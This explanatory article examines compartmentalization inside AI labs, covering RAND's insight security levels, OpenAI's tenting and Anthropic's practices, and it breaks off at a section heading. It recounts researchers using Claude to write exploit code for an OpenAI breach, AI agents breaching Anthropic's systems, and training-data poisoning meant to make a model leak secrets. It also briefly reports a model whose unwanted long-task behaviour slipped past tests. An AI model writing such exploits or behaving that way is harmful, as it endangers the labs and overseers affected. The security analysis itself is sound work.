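# Compartmentalization inside AI labs and its effect on internal debate

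## What is compartmentalization in an AI lab, and how does it work?

Compartmentalization means dividing an organization's sensitive information so that each person has access to only some of it. It usually follows a need-to-know rule, which gives people information only if their work requires it. Intelligence agencies and militaries rely on compartmentalization to reduce the risk of leaks (Fortune, 2026). Frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, have borrowed the practice from them.

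Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described compartmentalization on the Dwarkesh Podcast when Claude 2 was the company's current model. Anthropic had found changes to its models' architecture that made training more efficient, and it called them compute multipliers because each was equivalent to having more computing power. Only people who needed to know about a given multiplier learned of it, so very few employees could leak every secret, though more could leak one. Amodei compared this to how the intelligence community and resistance cells work, said that Anthropic had introduced it over the previous few months, and urged other labs to do the same. In support, he guaranteed that a company of a thousand people where everyone knows every secret has both a leaker and a spy.

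AI labs may keep four kinds of information from some of their own staff. The first is model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine how it behaves. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. The second is algorithmic insights, which are methods or design knowledge that make AI systems better or cheaper to build, such as a new architecture or a better way to clean training data. The third is what unreleased models can do. Labs use models internally before releasing them, or without ever releasing them (internal deployment), so some employees can know how strong a model is while others do not. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 Substack essay, argues that the labs' security lags behind the capabilities of these internally deployed models. The fourth is deals and plans, including contracts, partnerships, release dates, and the direction of the company.

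RAND, an American policy research organization, has published a detailed study of how to protect each of the first two. RAND mentions unreleased capabilities only briefly, as one of several places where a lab might draw an internal boundary. Deals fall outside its definition of an insight, which covers techniques, methods and design know-how. Anyone who wants to hide a contract from a lab's own researchers on security grounds therefore needs a separate argument.

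Compartmentalization in an AI lab means restricting what employees can learn about their colleagues' work. It goes further than ordinary corporate secrecy. A lab can refuse to publish its training methods and have every employee sign a nondisclosure agreement, yet still let its staff argue about those methods with each other. Labs restrict information internally mostly to keep it from outsiders, since each employee who knows a secret is one more person whom a rival can hire, a spy can bribe, or a friendly stranger can get talking at a conference. A lab may therefore exclude even employees it trusts completely. Whether or not they are trusted, excluded employees cannot object to a project they have not heard of, so compartmentalization affects internal debate as well as security.

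### Protecting weights and protecting insights

The case for restricting access among colleagues is much stronger for insights than for model weights, because the two differ in size and in which staff need them.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) treats weights as the easier thing to protect. A frontier model's weights take up terabytes, so copying them is easier to notice or prevent. They also concentrate a lot of value in one place. The report cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Many employees use the model, but few need to read the whole file, so a lab can give everyone else an interface that returns the model's answers and makes the weights hard to copy. At the second of the report's five security levels, the lab already keeps weights only on servers, never on laptops, which removes a whole class of attacks.

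The same report set aside the model's architecture because it is harder to secure than the weights. A description of an architecture is far smaller than the weights and can leave the company over a network or "in the mind of an engineer". Many more people also need it, including researchers looking for improvements and engineers making the model run faster. Situational Awareness' *Lock Down the Labs*, an essay of the same year, also distinguished weights, which it described as "a large file on a computer", from algorithmic secrets, the technical breakthroughs behind them.

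RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) covers the algorithmic insights that the earlier study left out. It begins with their value: between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance about every eight months, a roughly threefold gain each year. Stolen weights let a thief run one model immediately, whereas a stolen insight can be applied to every model the thief trains from then on. The report's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which tunes a model on people's preferences between its answers. An adversary who had stolen this technique before its publication would have made each of its own later language models more usable. This advantage depends on having the chips, data and engineers to use the insight, so the threat varies more from one thief to another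 than it does with weights.

Insights are also stored in many places. The same training method exists in code on a developer's hard drive, in internal documentation, in the company chat and in several people's memories. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues find no strong correlation between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to protect. Some of the most important insights are compact, so they can leak in ways that a terabyte file cannot. Participants in their workshop said that the attention mechanism behind today's language models was the kind of idea that could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

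This changes the list of attacks that a lab has to consider. Of the 44 in the 2026 study, 38 carry over from the work on weights and six are new. Five of the new ones involve someone watching, listening or talking: surveillance from outside the building, surveillance from inside it, reading over a shoulder, former employees, and conversation designed to draw a secret out of someone without their noticing. The sixth is poisoning a model's training data so that the model later reveals insights. The lab's own AI tools can also leak secrets between teams. A coding assistant with access to the whole codebase has broader permissions than any single employee, so it may complete one engineer's line with another team's confidential method.

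A lab therefore cannot secure insights in one place as it can weights, but it can reduce the number of places where a complete insight exists and the number of people who hold one. For this reason, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues make compartmentalization their "central organizing principle". They call it both an aspiration to centralize insights as far as possible and a compromise, because full centralization is extremely difficult and perhaps infeasible. Compartments limit the damage from any one breach, or its blast radius in the study's terms, and leave fewer people with complete knowledge of the lab's most sensitive techniques.

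### Five levels and one request for information

The study defines five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, each meant to withstand a stronger class of attacker. Each level includes the protections of the levels below it and builds on the corresponding protections for model weights.

| Level | Attacker, and resources for one operation | What separates one compartment from another |
|---|---|---|
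| ISL1 | One person with limited security expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Nothing |
| ISL2 | One broadly capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Managers' judgment and a need-to-know habit |
| ISL3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider | Formal compartments, with access rules that software enforces |
| ISL4 | 100 specialists with state resources, a year, up to $10 million | Separate encryption keys for each compartment |
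| ISL5 | 1,000 specialists with state resources, years, up to $1 billion | Separate facilities, staff and suppliers |

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues show how the levels affect an ordinary working day by telling one invented story several times. The story explains the mechanism but is not evidence of what any real lab does. A company named FrontierOrg has a training recipe that lets it match its competitors' capabilities with much less computing power. The Training Process team owns the recipe. Dr. Chen works on the Data Curation team, and she needs to understand how the recipe's efficiency depends on the make-up of the training data so that her team can decide what data to prioritize next.

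With no protection at all, she messages a colleague on Slack. Without anyone's approval, he pastes the entire recipe, along with the settings and the internal analysis that produced them, into a channel that dozens of employees can see, and she downloads it to her laptop. An insight worth hundreds of millions of dollars in computing costs is now on a portable device and in a commercial chat service, and the company has no record of who has read it or how many copies exist.

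At ISL1, staff log in with more than a password, and the company encrypts and logs its messages. Any employee who has logged in can still read anything, so Dr. Chen can open the other team's repository herself and read the full recipe. An attacker with one stolen set of credentials could also read everything. The study labels this stage "current best practice", although Anthropic's scheme of restricting each compute multiplier, as Amodei described it, was already stricter.

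The first restriction appears at ISL2. Dr. Chen no longer has access to the Training Process repository, so she asks her manager, who asks the other team's lead. The lead sends back a summary of how the recipe's efficiency varies with the composition of the data but withholds the recipe itself, reasoning that her work does not require it. Managers enforce these restrictions without software. They withhold information by default and expect a reason before sharing it more widely, and two managers could reasonably disagree about how much to share.

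At ISL3 the company turns that habit into a structure, introducing the kind of measures most people associate with secret projects. The attackers it defends against now include insiders, meaning people with legitimate access who steal, leak or misuse information. It relies mainly on four measures.

Each compartment has a code word that reveals nothing about its contents. In the story, the Training Process compartment is called ALPINE and Data Curation is called SUMMIT. Staff use these names in tickets, messages and access systems, so someone who sees "ALPINE" in a calendar learns little more than that a compartment exists. The company also keeps the key that links code words to subjects secret.

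An authorization list records which named people may enter a compartment and what they may do there. Adding or removing a name requires documented approval. The company's login systems read the list directly, so a person removed from it loses access to every connected system at once. The study's overview introduces these lists at ISL2, but its detailed appendices introduce them at ISL3. A list of approved staff is also central to what people at OpenAI reportedly call tenting.

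The usual nondisclosure agreement forbids an employee to share confidential information with outsiders. A compartment-specific agreement names the compartment by its code word, forbids the signatory to share its contents with colleagues in other compartments, and states the consequences for doing so. An employee can therefore breach a contract by speaking candidly with a colleague.

The last device is the logged transfer, which lets information move between compartments only through a channel that records the transfer and tags the information with its origin and sensitivity. Monitoring software checks for unusual patterns, such as one person collecting material from several compartments.

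When Dr. Chen asks her question at ISL3, the owner of the ALPINE compartment has to authorize an answer. A researcher with ALPINE access writes a sanitized summary of how efficiency varies with the data, leaving out the techniques and settings. The summary goes to SUMMIT through the logged channel. Because nothing has passed from ALPINE to SUMMIT before, the system raises an alert.

That alert could also discourage internal debate. The study presents it as an obstacle to spies, and it is one, because a recruited employee who tried to gather the lab's methods piece by piece would leave a trail. But an employee who asked several projects for details because they were worried about where the work was heading would leave much the same trail. Someone on the security team would have to tell the two apart, and the worried employee might reasonably want to avoid that inquiry.

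ISL4 enforces compartments with cryptography instead of policy. ALPINE and SUMMIT each have their own encryption keys, so an attacker who controls every SUMMIT server still learns nothing about ALPINE except what someone has sent to SUMMIT. Dr. Chen's request now needs approval from two authorized ALPINE staff. Her copy of the summary carries a unique hidden marker that would identify her as the source if that copy turned up elsewhere. The operating system also applies the summary's restrictions to anything she makes from it. If she writes a memo that draws on the summary, she cannot send the memo to an unapproved destination without an explicit, recorded exemption.

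At ISL5 she cannot approach anyone in ALPINE because she does not know who works there. The two groups work in separate, shielded facilities. Nobody may belong to both, and anyone moving from one to the other must first serve a cooling-off period. Her question goes to an administrative office whose staff may see that a request exists but not its technical content. Inside ALPINE, two researchers prepare the summary together and a security officer reviews it. Two people then carry it on removable media to a designated handover point, and the company wipes the media afterwards. The purpose of these rules is to force an attacker who wants both compartments to recruit someone in each or break into each separately.

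From ISL2 upwards, Dr. Chen receives much the same description of how efficiency changes with the data, but asking for more detail gets harder as the level rises. At ISL2 she could argue through her manager that the summary was too thin, and the team lead could agree on the spot. At ISL3 the same request would need a new authorization and another log entry. At ISL5 she would be arguing with an office that does not understand the question and acts on behalf of people who have never met her.

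### The costs, and who assessed them

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think ISL1 and ISL2 would impose almost no burden, and they expect that many labs already have such measures. ISL3 would bring noticeable constraints, though they judge these no worse than what security-conscious defense contractors accept. ISL4 and ISL5 would change how a lab operates. At ISL4, staff who handle critical insights need approval for foreign travel, and those with access to the most sensitive ones disclose relationships that could expose them to coercion. The company reviews papers and blog posts that touch on sensitive work, and a surveillance program compares building-entry records with meetings and the content of staff communications. ISL5 forbids remote work on insights and may require people to live on or next to the site. Some of these measures would take years to prepare and might need a government's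 help.

Compartmentalization can hinder the research itself. According to the study, the ISL5 rule against belonging to two compartments is particularly challenging because AI researchers often need to combine insights from several areas. Dr. Chen's question is a small example, because the best choice of data depends on the recipe, and presumably vice versa. She knows what to ask in most of the story, but a researcher who didn't know that the other team's work bore on hers would never send the request.

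The experts whom the RAND team consulted agreed on several points, including that insights need fairly sophisticated compartments and that people are a bigger risk than software. They split over measures that would do serious harm to productivity, collaboration and organizational culture, which the study describes as highly controversial. They disagreed about whether a particular lab's secrets were worth the disruption, though neither side generally denied that strong security was needed or that it was burdensome. They also disagreed about physical measures such as soundproof rooms and shielded facilities. Experts from the intelligence world mostly considered these essential, while some with a background in ordinary cybersecurity doubted that they were necessary or worth the money.

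Twenty experts took part in the May 2025 workshop and the written exercises around it. Four came from security engineering and four from security leadership, and others specialized in hardware, human espionage or supply-chain attacks. One had a background in AI research and one in AI safety. The panel was suited to judging how secrets get out, but few of its members had the background to judge what happens to a research group when its members can no longer read each other's work, so their agreement on compartments should carry more weight on the first question.

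Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call the framework "conditional rather than prescriptive". It lists the measures a company would probably need if it wanted to protect a certain insight against a certain attacker. They take no position on which insights deserve protection, or on whether wider circulation of AI methods would be good or bad for society. A lab could reasonably choose the fourth level for its weights and the second for its insights. A company that cites the study in support of ISL4 therefore still has to show that it needs that level, given its secrets and the attackers it faces.

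At every level from ISL2 up, people decide what to tell Dr. Chen by asking what she needs to choose the data, which may be much less than she would need to judge whether FrontierOrg should train the model at all. Suppose, going beyond the RAND scenario, that the recipe also made some dangerous capability much cheaper to train, or that the company meant to use the savings to release a model six months earlier. The summary would mention neither, and the colleague who wrote it would have followed the rules exactly. ISL2 does require a channel through which staff can report security concerns without reprisal, but the belief that a project is a mistake is not a security concern. To object effectively, she would have to know that a decision was coming, have the relevant facts and be able to reach the people making it. A need-to-know rule based only on her task doesn't provide for any of these.

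## How restricted is information inside the main labs?

OpenAI and Anthropic both keep certain technical secrets from colleagues who don't work on them, but share a great deal of other information internally. There is more evidence about OpenAI, because former employees and unnamed insiders have described the company to reporters and it has responded to some of their claims. Their accounts differ, apparently because they describe different parts of the company. Some insiders remember a project that people could not discuss in front of uncleared colleagues, while others remember a codebase where an engineer could look up projects far from their own.

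### OpenAI's tents

In July 2025 the Financial Times, citing several unnamed people close to OpenAI, reported that the company had tightened its internal security, and other outlets relayed the details. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025), OpenAI was developing its internal projects under a system called "tenting", which limited information about a project to people the company had formally admitted to it and told what it was. The restrictions covered conversations as well as code and data. The best-known example is o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI developed in 2024 under the code name Strawberry. According to McKay's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown*, only employees cleared for Strawberry could discuss it in the office's communal spaces.

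RAND's third level of protection includes code names and lists of admitted staff. The press accounts leave out how information legitimately left a tent. For example, a researcher on another team might have needed to know how Strawberry responded to a certain kind of training data, as Dr. Chen did with her recipe. It is unclear from them whether the researcher could have asked for a summary, or whom to ask.

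City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle* described even senior staff as walled off from one another, depending on the project. The other outlets did not repeat this claim, so it deserves some caution. If the claim is right, the tents kept information from the wider workforce and also left some experienced people, whose objections might have carried weight, outside projects that their peers were running.

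OpenAI also installed fingerprint scanners, which can keep colleagues as well as strangers out of a room. Its new network rules mostly concern outsiders. Under a "deny-by-default" policy, internal systems cannot connect to the internet unless someone has approved the connection. The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security* linked this policy to stopping model weights from leaking. OpenAI also cut some machines off from outside networks altogether, though the summaries differ on how many. SiliconANGLE wrote of portions of the infrastructure, while City AM wrote that sensitive projects now took place in isolated, offline environments. Taking a machine offline doesn't determine which employees may log in to it, so the offline systems add little to the evidence that OpenAI hid projects from its own staff.

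One insider told the Financial Times that under OpenAI's tents "you either had everything or nothing". The same person said that, over time, the company began giving more people access to the particular things they needed while keeping other things from them. The first arrangement sounds crude even as security, since someone who needed one detail would have had to be told everything or go without. The later one probably let more employees know something about restricted work, but fewer know all of it.

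SiliconANGLE and City AM both reported that the tents had slowed collaboration between teams, and City AM added that some teams were frustrated. Neither outlet reported that the tents had stopped anyone from objecting to a project, or that OpenAI had made a worse decision because the right person was outside the tent.

### The restrictions began before DeepSeek

OpenAI was already restricting information about Strawberry by the middle of 2024, before the Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival model in January 2025. Reuters' *Exclusive-OpenAI working on new reasoning technology under code name ‘Strawberry’* (2024), published in July, drew on an internal document that the agency had seen in May and on a person who said that how Strawberry worked was "a tightly kept secret even within OpenAI". Press accounts still tend to present the lockdown as an answer to DeepSeek. OpenAI accused DeepSeek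 of having copied its models, and The Decoder listed the new measures as OpenAI's response.

The Financial Times seems to have been right that OpenAI began tightening security before DeepSeek's release. According to OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats*, which links to the newspaper's report, OpenAI began strengthening its security in 2024 and accelerated the clampdown after the release. McKay dated the first changes to the summer of 2024. Several outlets counted the hiring of Dane Stuckey, Palantir's former security chief, among the new measures, and he joined OpenAI in October 2024. OpenAI told the Financial Times that it was investing in security generally and was not reacting to a specific incident.

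DeepSeek is also an odd reason for tents, because they would not prevent what it allegedly did. OpenAI accused it of distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. (DeepSeek has not commented.) Anyone who can ask a model enough questions can collect its answers without learning anything that OpenAI's researchers keep from each other. Still, a person close to OpenAI's security team said that the episode "prompted OpenAI to be much more rigorous", and alarm over distillation plausibly sped up precautions against other kinds of copying. That could explain why the restrictions tightened in 2025, but not why OpenAI already had them.

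Part of the pressure for restrictions came from OpenAI's own employees. In November 2026 Reuters published a report on the company's security, which NDTV carried. Five people familiar with the matter told Reuters that some staff had raised concerns with top leaders and the board even before ChatGPT launched in late 2022. These employees argued that outsiders, including foreign governments, could obtain sensitive information relatively easily. Some came to think that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic.

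In 2023 Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher at OpenAI, wrote an internal memo about his fear of Chinese infiltration, titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab". He later showed it to some board members, after a hacker had taken details about GPT-4. OpenAI said that the hacker had reached only Slack channels available to the whole company. If so, any employee could read details about its flagship model at that time. About a year later, OpenAI was keeping its next important method secret from most, or at least many, of the same people.

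These dissenters wanted less internal openness, which doesn't fit the view that executives impose secrecy on a reluctant staff. They also reached the board, so OpenAI had some way for staff to take an objection to the top, whatever the board did with it.

### One repository for most of the code

According to the people who spoke to Reuters in 2026, OpenAI still shared its code fairly openly inside the company. It stored most of the code in a single shared repository, or monorepo. Anyone with access could see the technical details of many of the company's projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. OpenAI had also kept much of its research documentation on GitHub and Slack. The repository's size and complexity may once have offered some protection, but AI agents can now sift through that much material, so a curious employee or a thief no longer needs weeks to find sensitive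 details.

OpenAI disputed the implication, saying that much of its most sensitive work is in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the shared repository does not contain all of its code, the critical details of its models or the model weights. One of the insiders agreed that the company had restricted access to sensitive work.

The two sides may disagree less than it seems. OpenAI did not deny that staff could read about projects unrelated to their own. It said that *much of* its most sensitive work was elsewhere, so some of it may not have been. The insiders did not say that they had found Strawberry or another tented project in the shared code. Nearly everything both sides have said fits a company that restricts access to a few projects and lets staff read about most of the others.

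It is less clear how long the openness lasted, because the insiders mostly used the past tense and Reuters gave no dates for the access they described. The repository was still in use in July 2026, when outside security researchers broke in and reached it. In August, according to one of Reuters' sources, the executive leading a new internal security initiative moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to its security infrastructure. OpenAI may therefore be restricting some of the access the insiders described.

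Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who joined OpenAI in May 2024 and left about a year later, was there for both Strawberry and the lockdown. His *Reflections on OpenAI* (2025) is a rare first-hand account published under the writer's own name. He confirmed the "giant monorepo" and described a company where people moved easily between teams. When his group needed help to launch Codex, a coding agent, they asked ChatGPT's engineering managers, and two experienced people joined them the next day. Executives regularly joined discussions on Slack. Although he worked on products, he came away with a general understanding of how OpenAI trains large models.

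French-Owen nevertheless called OpenAI "a very secretive place". It had a handful of Slack workspaces with different permissions, and it guarded its revenue and rate of spending more closely than other information. He said he couldn't tell anyone in detail what he was working on, but he seems to have meant people outside the company, since he had just been describing the press, strangers with fixed opinions of OpenAI, and Twitter users who ran bots to spot upcoming features.

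French-Owen also regularly read news about OpenAI in the press before the company had announced it internally. Many employees learned of their own company's plans at the same time as the public, when it was often too late to argue against them. He gave no examples, so the stories could have concerned anything from a major contract to a minor feature.

Some ignorance at OpenAI had nothing to do with secrecy. When French-Owen asked early on about the roadmap for the next quarter, colleagues told him that it didn't exist, though it did by the time he left. He counted three or four prototypes of Codex in circulation before the company settled on launching one, and about half a dozen code libraries that did the same job. He attributed this duplication to a culture in which small groups started things without asking permission, so it isn't proof that teams couldn't see each other's work. People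 will also miss a lot of unrestricted information in a company that grew from a little over 1,000 people to more than 3,000 in a year.

OpenAI may have stayed open for reasons other than debate. According to Reuters, both OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to keep a more open research culture because it attracts employees and encourages the creativity behind breakthroughs. Will DePue, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI in April 2026, wrote on X that in so tense a competition, AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". If he is right, staff could read one another's code largely because locking it up would have slowed them down. They would have no particular claim to that access if the company found a way to restrict it without slowing work.

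### Tracing a leak

OpenAI reportedly also uses a customized ChatGPT to work out who has talked to the press. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT* summarized a report by the technology news site The Information, which relied on one person familiar with the matter. When an article about OpenAI's internal operations appears, the security team gives the text to the tool, which can search internal documents and employees' Slack messages and email. It identifies files or channels that contain the published information and shows who had access. It is unclear whether OpenAI has caught anyone this way.

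The tool would work much better at a compartmentalized company. If the leaked fact had appeared in a channel open to all 3,000 employees, the search would return every name and be nearly useless, but it would return 40 names if the fact had appeared only in the files of a 40-person tent. Restricting who may read something therefore also makes it riskier for those readers to repeat it.

The effect on internal debate is less direct. The Information's source described a search for people who talk to reporters, which should not turn up an employee who argues only with colleagues. But staff at OpenAI argue largely on Slack. French-Owen received about ten emails in his whole time there, and Palazzolo's *The Enterprise Data War Hits OpenAI* cites former employees who said everyone at the company used Slack constantly to discuss their work. An employee who had written down doubts about a project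 might come under suspicion if the same doubts later appeared in a newspaper, so some would presumably write less. This is a guess about how people would react, because the tool is known from only one unnamed source and no case of its use against anyone has been reported.

### Anthropic: secret methods and open talk

Anthropic limited access to its technical secrets while it was still small, before Strawberry was publicly known. When Amodei described the need-to-know rule for compute multipliers to Dwarkesh Patel in 2023, he compared Anthropic's security with that of other 150-person companies, so Anthropic was much smaller than the thousand-person company in his warning about leakers and spies.

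The habit may be partly personal. Amodei recalled in the same conversation that he had shown an early document about scaling up AI to only a few people, and other documents to almost no one. He said he had been inspired a little by reading about Leo Szilard, the physicist who kept his early work on nuclear weapons secret.

Amodei would not describe the compartments in more detail. Later in the interview, he said that AI companies can compete openly over who does the best safety research but have to do much of their security work quietly. This makes compartmentalization hard to study. A lab with elaborate compartments has good reason not to describe them, so a lack of public detail is weak evidence that a lab has few.

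Amodei says he discusses strategy openly with Anthropic's staff. In *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei says he spends up to 40% of his time*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported his description of a talk he gives to the company every two weeks, which staff call the "Dario Vision Quest". He brings a document of three or four pages and speaks for an hour about subjects such as product strategy, geopolitics and the AI industry. He said a large fraction of the company, which then had about 2,500 employees, attends. He takes questions at the talk and answers more in a Slack channel during the week. He said he can be "entirely unfiltered" with employees because Anthropic tries to hire people it trusts.

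If this is accurate, an ordinary Anthropic employee knows much more about where the company is heading than a strict need-to-know rule would allow. They can also question the chief executive, which Dr. Chen could not do even through her manager. Anthropic would then be withholding the methods behind its models while sharing much of the reasoning behind its plans. But employees may need to know about some methods to judge the plans. A method that makes training far cheaper also changes how soon a dangerous model could arrive, and someone who had never heard of it might misjudge how urgent a safety measure was.

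However, this description comes from Amodei himself, on a podcast where he was explaining how well he had held the company together. He chooses what goes into the document, and employees can question him only about what he raises or what they already know, so they can't ask about a deal they have never heard of. He may also be telling them about decisions he has already made. In the month of the interview, Anthropic dropped its pledge not to continue training its AI past a certain level of capability unless it could guarantee adequate safety measures. Quiroz-Gutierrez mentioned this change but did not report whether staff had known it was coming or had argued about it, which would be a better test of the company's candor than the length of the talks.

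Employees also seem to discuss some technical matters fairly freely. In late October 2026, a security startup claimed to have accessed Slack channels where Anthropic staff discussed sensitive details of the company's models. Anthropic described the exposed data more mildly, as including business contacts and basic user account records. Nobody has said how many employees could read those channels.

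### How many people are left out?

None of these accounts describes who can see what inside Google DeepMind, Meta's superintelligence group or xAI. Reuters reported that a jury convicted a former Google employee of stealing thousands of pages of confidential information about the company's AI technology. The case shows that one person could obtain a lot of information, but not how Google divides up its projects. The other three companies' practices can't be inferred from those of OpenAI and Anthropic, especially since those two differ so much from each other.

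The accounts also don't give the share of staff who had access to Strawberry or any other restricted project. They give total headcounts, but describe the people with access only in phrases, such as the "very small number" who, according to Amodei, could leak all of Anthropic's multipliers. In mid-2024, a project limited to 100 people would have excluded about nine in ten OpenAI employees, and one limited to 500 would have excluded about half. "Tightly kept" suggests a number closer to 100, but the description comes from one source, who gave no count.

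Growth alone could have increased the share of staff who were excluded. If a tent stayed at 100 people while OpenAI grew from 1,000 to 3,000, it would have gone from including a tenth of the company to a thirtieth. French-Owen noted that after a year he had worked there longer than roughly 70 percent of staff. Since OpenAI was already restricting Strawberry by that summer, most of those newer employees had hardly known the company without tents. They may have found it normal not to ask about other people's projects.

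Employees outside a tent could still know something about what was in it. From mid-July 2024 any OpenAI employee could read in the press that Strawberry existed and roughly what it was for. In August Sam Altman, the chief executive, posted a picture of strawberries. Around the same time, Palazzolo's *OpenAI Shows ‘Strawberry’ AI to the Feds* reported that OpenAI had demonstrated the technology to American national security officials over the summer. Some government officials had therefore seen Strawberry at work while OpenAI's own uncleared staff were not supposed to discuss it in a shared office. Those staff knew enough to ask whether the company should be building Strawberry, but probably too little to dispute a claim that it was safe.

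Labs also limit who may try their unreleased models. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) reports that a model trained for long tasks had behaved in unwanted ways that the company's existing tests had missed. OpenAI had allowed only limited internal use of the model, and it suspended access after seeing the failures. It may have set that limit for safety rather than secrecy, but either way, staff without access had to rely on colleagues or wait for the company's statement to learn how the model behaved.

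The claim that labs keep key facts from most of their staff is best supported for technical methods. Anthropic's chief executive has said that the company restricts them, and several people have said the same of OpenAI. The claim is plausible for OpenAI's finances, though French-Owen did not say who could see the figures. It was wrong for years about ordinary product code at OpenAI, and it conflicts with the only detailed description available of how Anthropic shares strategy, which comes from its chief executive.

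The open code is more worrying for security than it is reassuring for internal debate. A repository shows how a company's software works, but it would not normally reveal that executives are negotiating a contract or have brought a release forward by three months. An engineer with access to all of OpenAI's shared code could still have learned about the company's next big partnership from a newspaper.

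## Does restricting access keep the secrets?

Restricting access keeps some secrets for longer and limits how many a lab loses at once. It works best against an intruder who has taken over an ordinary employee's account. It does almost nothing to stop a rival from learning from the lab's public product, and little to stop leaks by the few people who have to know everything.

### The arithmetic of leaks

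The risk of a leak grows with the number of people who know a secret. Suppose n people know it, and each has the same probability p of leaking it in a given year, independently of the others. Each person keeps the secret that year with probability 1 − p, so all of them keep it with probability (1 − p)^n, and the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

| People who know the secret | p = 0.05% | p = 0.5% | p = 5% |
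|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1% | 9.5% | 64% |
| 200 | 9.5% | 63% | nearly 100% |
| 2,000 | 63% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

These values of p are hypothetical. At 0.5%, a company of 1,000 people who all know a secret has a 99% chance of a leak within a year, so Amodei's guarantee about a company of that size would be close to right. But the benefit of a small tent depends heavily on p, and is greatest when p is neither very low nor very high. If only one person in 2,000 leaks each year, a secret shared by 200 people is already fairly safe. If one in 20 does, even a tent of 20 will probably leak within the year.

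They also delay leaks rather than prevent them permanently. With p at 0.5%, a 20-person tent has about a 5% chance of leaking within six months, but a 39% chance within five years. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that some innovations give an advantage for only weeks, while others might stay valuable for years, until rivals discover the same thing or something better replaces it. A tent may well keep a secret until a short-lived advantage has ended.

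The best argument for compartments is that some employees will leak, and a lab can't reliably identify them in advance but can limit what they know. In a lab with 2,000 staff and 100 secrets, if 0.5% of staff leaked each year, that would be about ten people. If everyone knew everything, any one of the ten could give away all 100 secrets. If the lab divided the secrets among separate groups of 20, one secret per group, the ten could give away only about ten secrets between them.

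The secrets that restricted access protects could matter a great deal. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, better algorithms and growing computing power have together increased the effective computing power behind frontier models more than tenfold a year. A thief without enough chips to use a stolen method could sell it to someone who has them. Some methods for improving a finished model are also cheap enough for a small team to apply to publicly available models, so a leak could spread dangerous capabilities as well as cost the lab money.

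The formula is too simple in several ways. Spies look for employees who know something valuable, so p may be higher inside a tent than outside it. On the other hand, a lab can vet 20 people more thoroughly than 2,000, and each of the 20 knows that suspicion would fall on a short list. Leaks may also cluster, for example after an unpopular decision. For the same average p, clustering makes a year without any leak more likely but makes a bad year worse. Finally, the formula counts only people who leak, but a hacker can steal a secret even if every employee is loyal.

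### Outsiders who got in

The 2023 intrusion into OpenAI is a straightforward case for compartments, since the hacker reached only company-wide Slack channels, by the company's account in NDTV. The hacker would probably have learned much less if OpenAI had limited details about GPT-4 to channels for the people who needed them. OpenAI's existing restrictions may also have worked, since its statement implies that the hacker did not get into any narrower channels.

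Mint's *Hackers used Anthropic's Claude to break into OpenAI* describes how researchers at the cybersecurity company Hacktron AI reached OpenAI's shared code repository through its public discussion forum in July 2026. They found a bug in how Discourse, the outside software that runs the forum, processed image files. They asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to write code that would exploit the bug, but it failed. Anthropic released Opus 5 that evening, and by the next day the new model had produced working code. The researchers then took login tokens, strings of characters that let a user into an online service, from the forum's server. Some belonged to OpenAI employees and also worked on ChatGPT, which gave access to the company's private code. The researchers suggested a harmless edit to one file as proof and went no further.

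People familiar with OpenAI's architecture told the reporter that the repository held algorithmic secrets that make its models faster and more efficient, though probably not the model weights. OpenAI says the critical details of its models are elsewhere, which is hard to reconcile with that account. Its own review found only "limited reads" of information about the repository and of code changes. Even so, one employee's token gave access to code for many projects, and compartments would have reduced that access.

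OpenAI fixed the problem by narrowing what forum tokens could do and cancelling the affected ones, without cutting off anyone's access to a colleague's code. Tom's Hardware's *Hackers breach OpenAI using Claude tools* reported that the fix took less than 14 hours and that the researchers received a $6,500 reward. The case for compartments rests on flaws that nobody has found yet. OpenAI probably had other flaws, since its president, Greg Brockman, said that a later audit had found "a number of serious issues", which the company then fixed. Three people also told Reuters that OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools, although it says it now does.

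Cathedral Systems, the startup that got into Anthropic's Slack, was founded by former staff of DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office. It was testing Anthropic's defenses under a program that pays outsiders to report flaws. According to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*, Cathedral's researchers failed for several days, then deployed AI agents that found a way in through other companies' business software in less than 12 hours. Besides the Slack messages, the agents reached meeting transcripts, salaries and job offers.

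The two companies disagree about how serious this was. Anthropic said that Cathedral had accessed a limited set of sales, human resources and IT systems, but no source code or model weights, and that its own monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it. According to Inc. Russia, relaying the Washington Post, Anthropic also accused Cathedral of exaggerating the national security implications. Alex Stamos, the security chief at the AI company Cognition, reviewed the findings and considered them serious.

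If Anthropic is right, the separation between its business systems and its code held. Restricting Slack channels might also have kept the agents away from discussions of its models, but this depends on how they got in. Software that connects to Slack for a whole department may be able to read a combination of channels that no single employee can, in which case limiting each employee's access would not have kept the data separate. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Пробили захист за 12 годин*, an Anthropic developer had already resigned publicly in September and criticized the company for discussing critical work on ordinary messaging services such as Slack.

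### Insiders, convicted and accused

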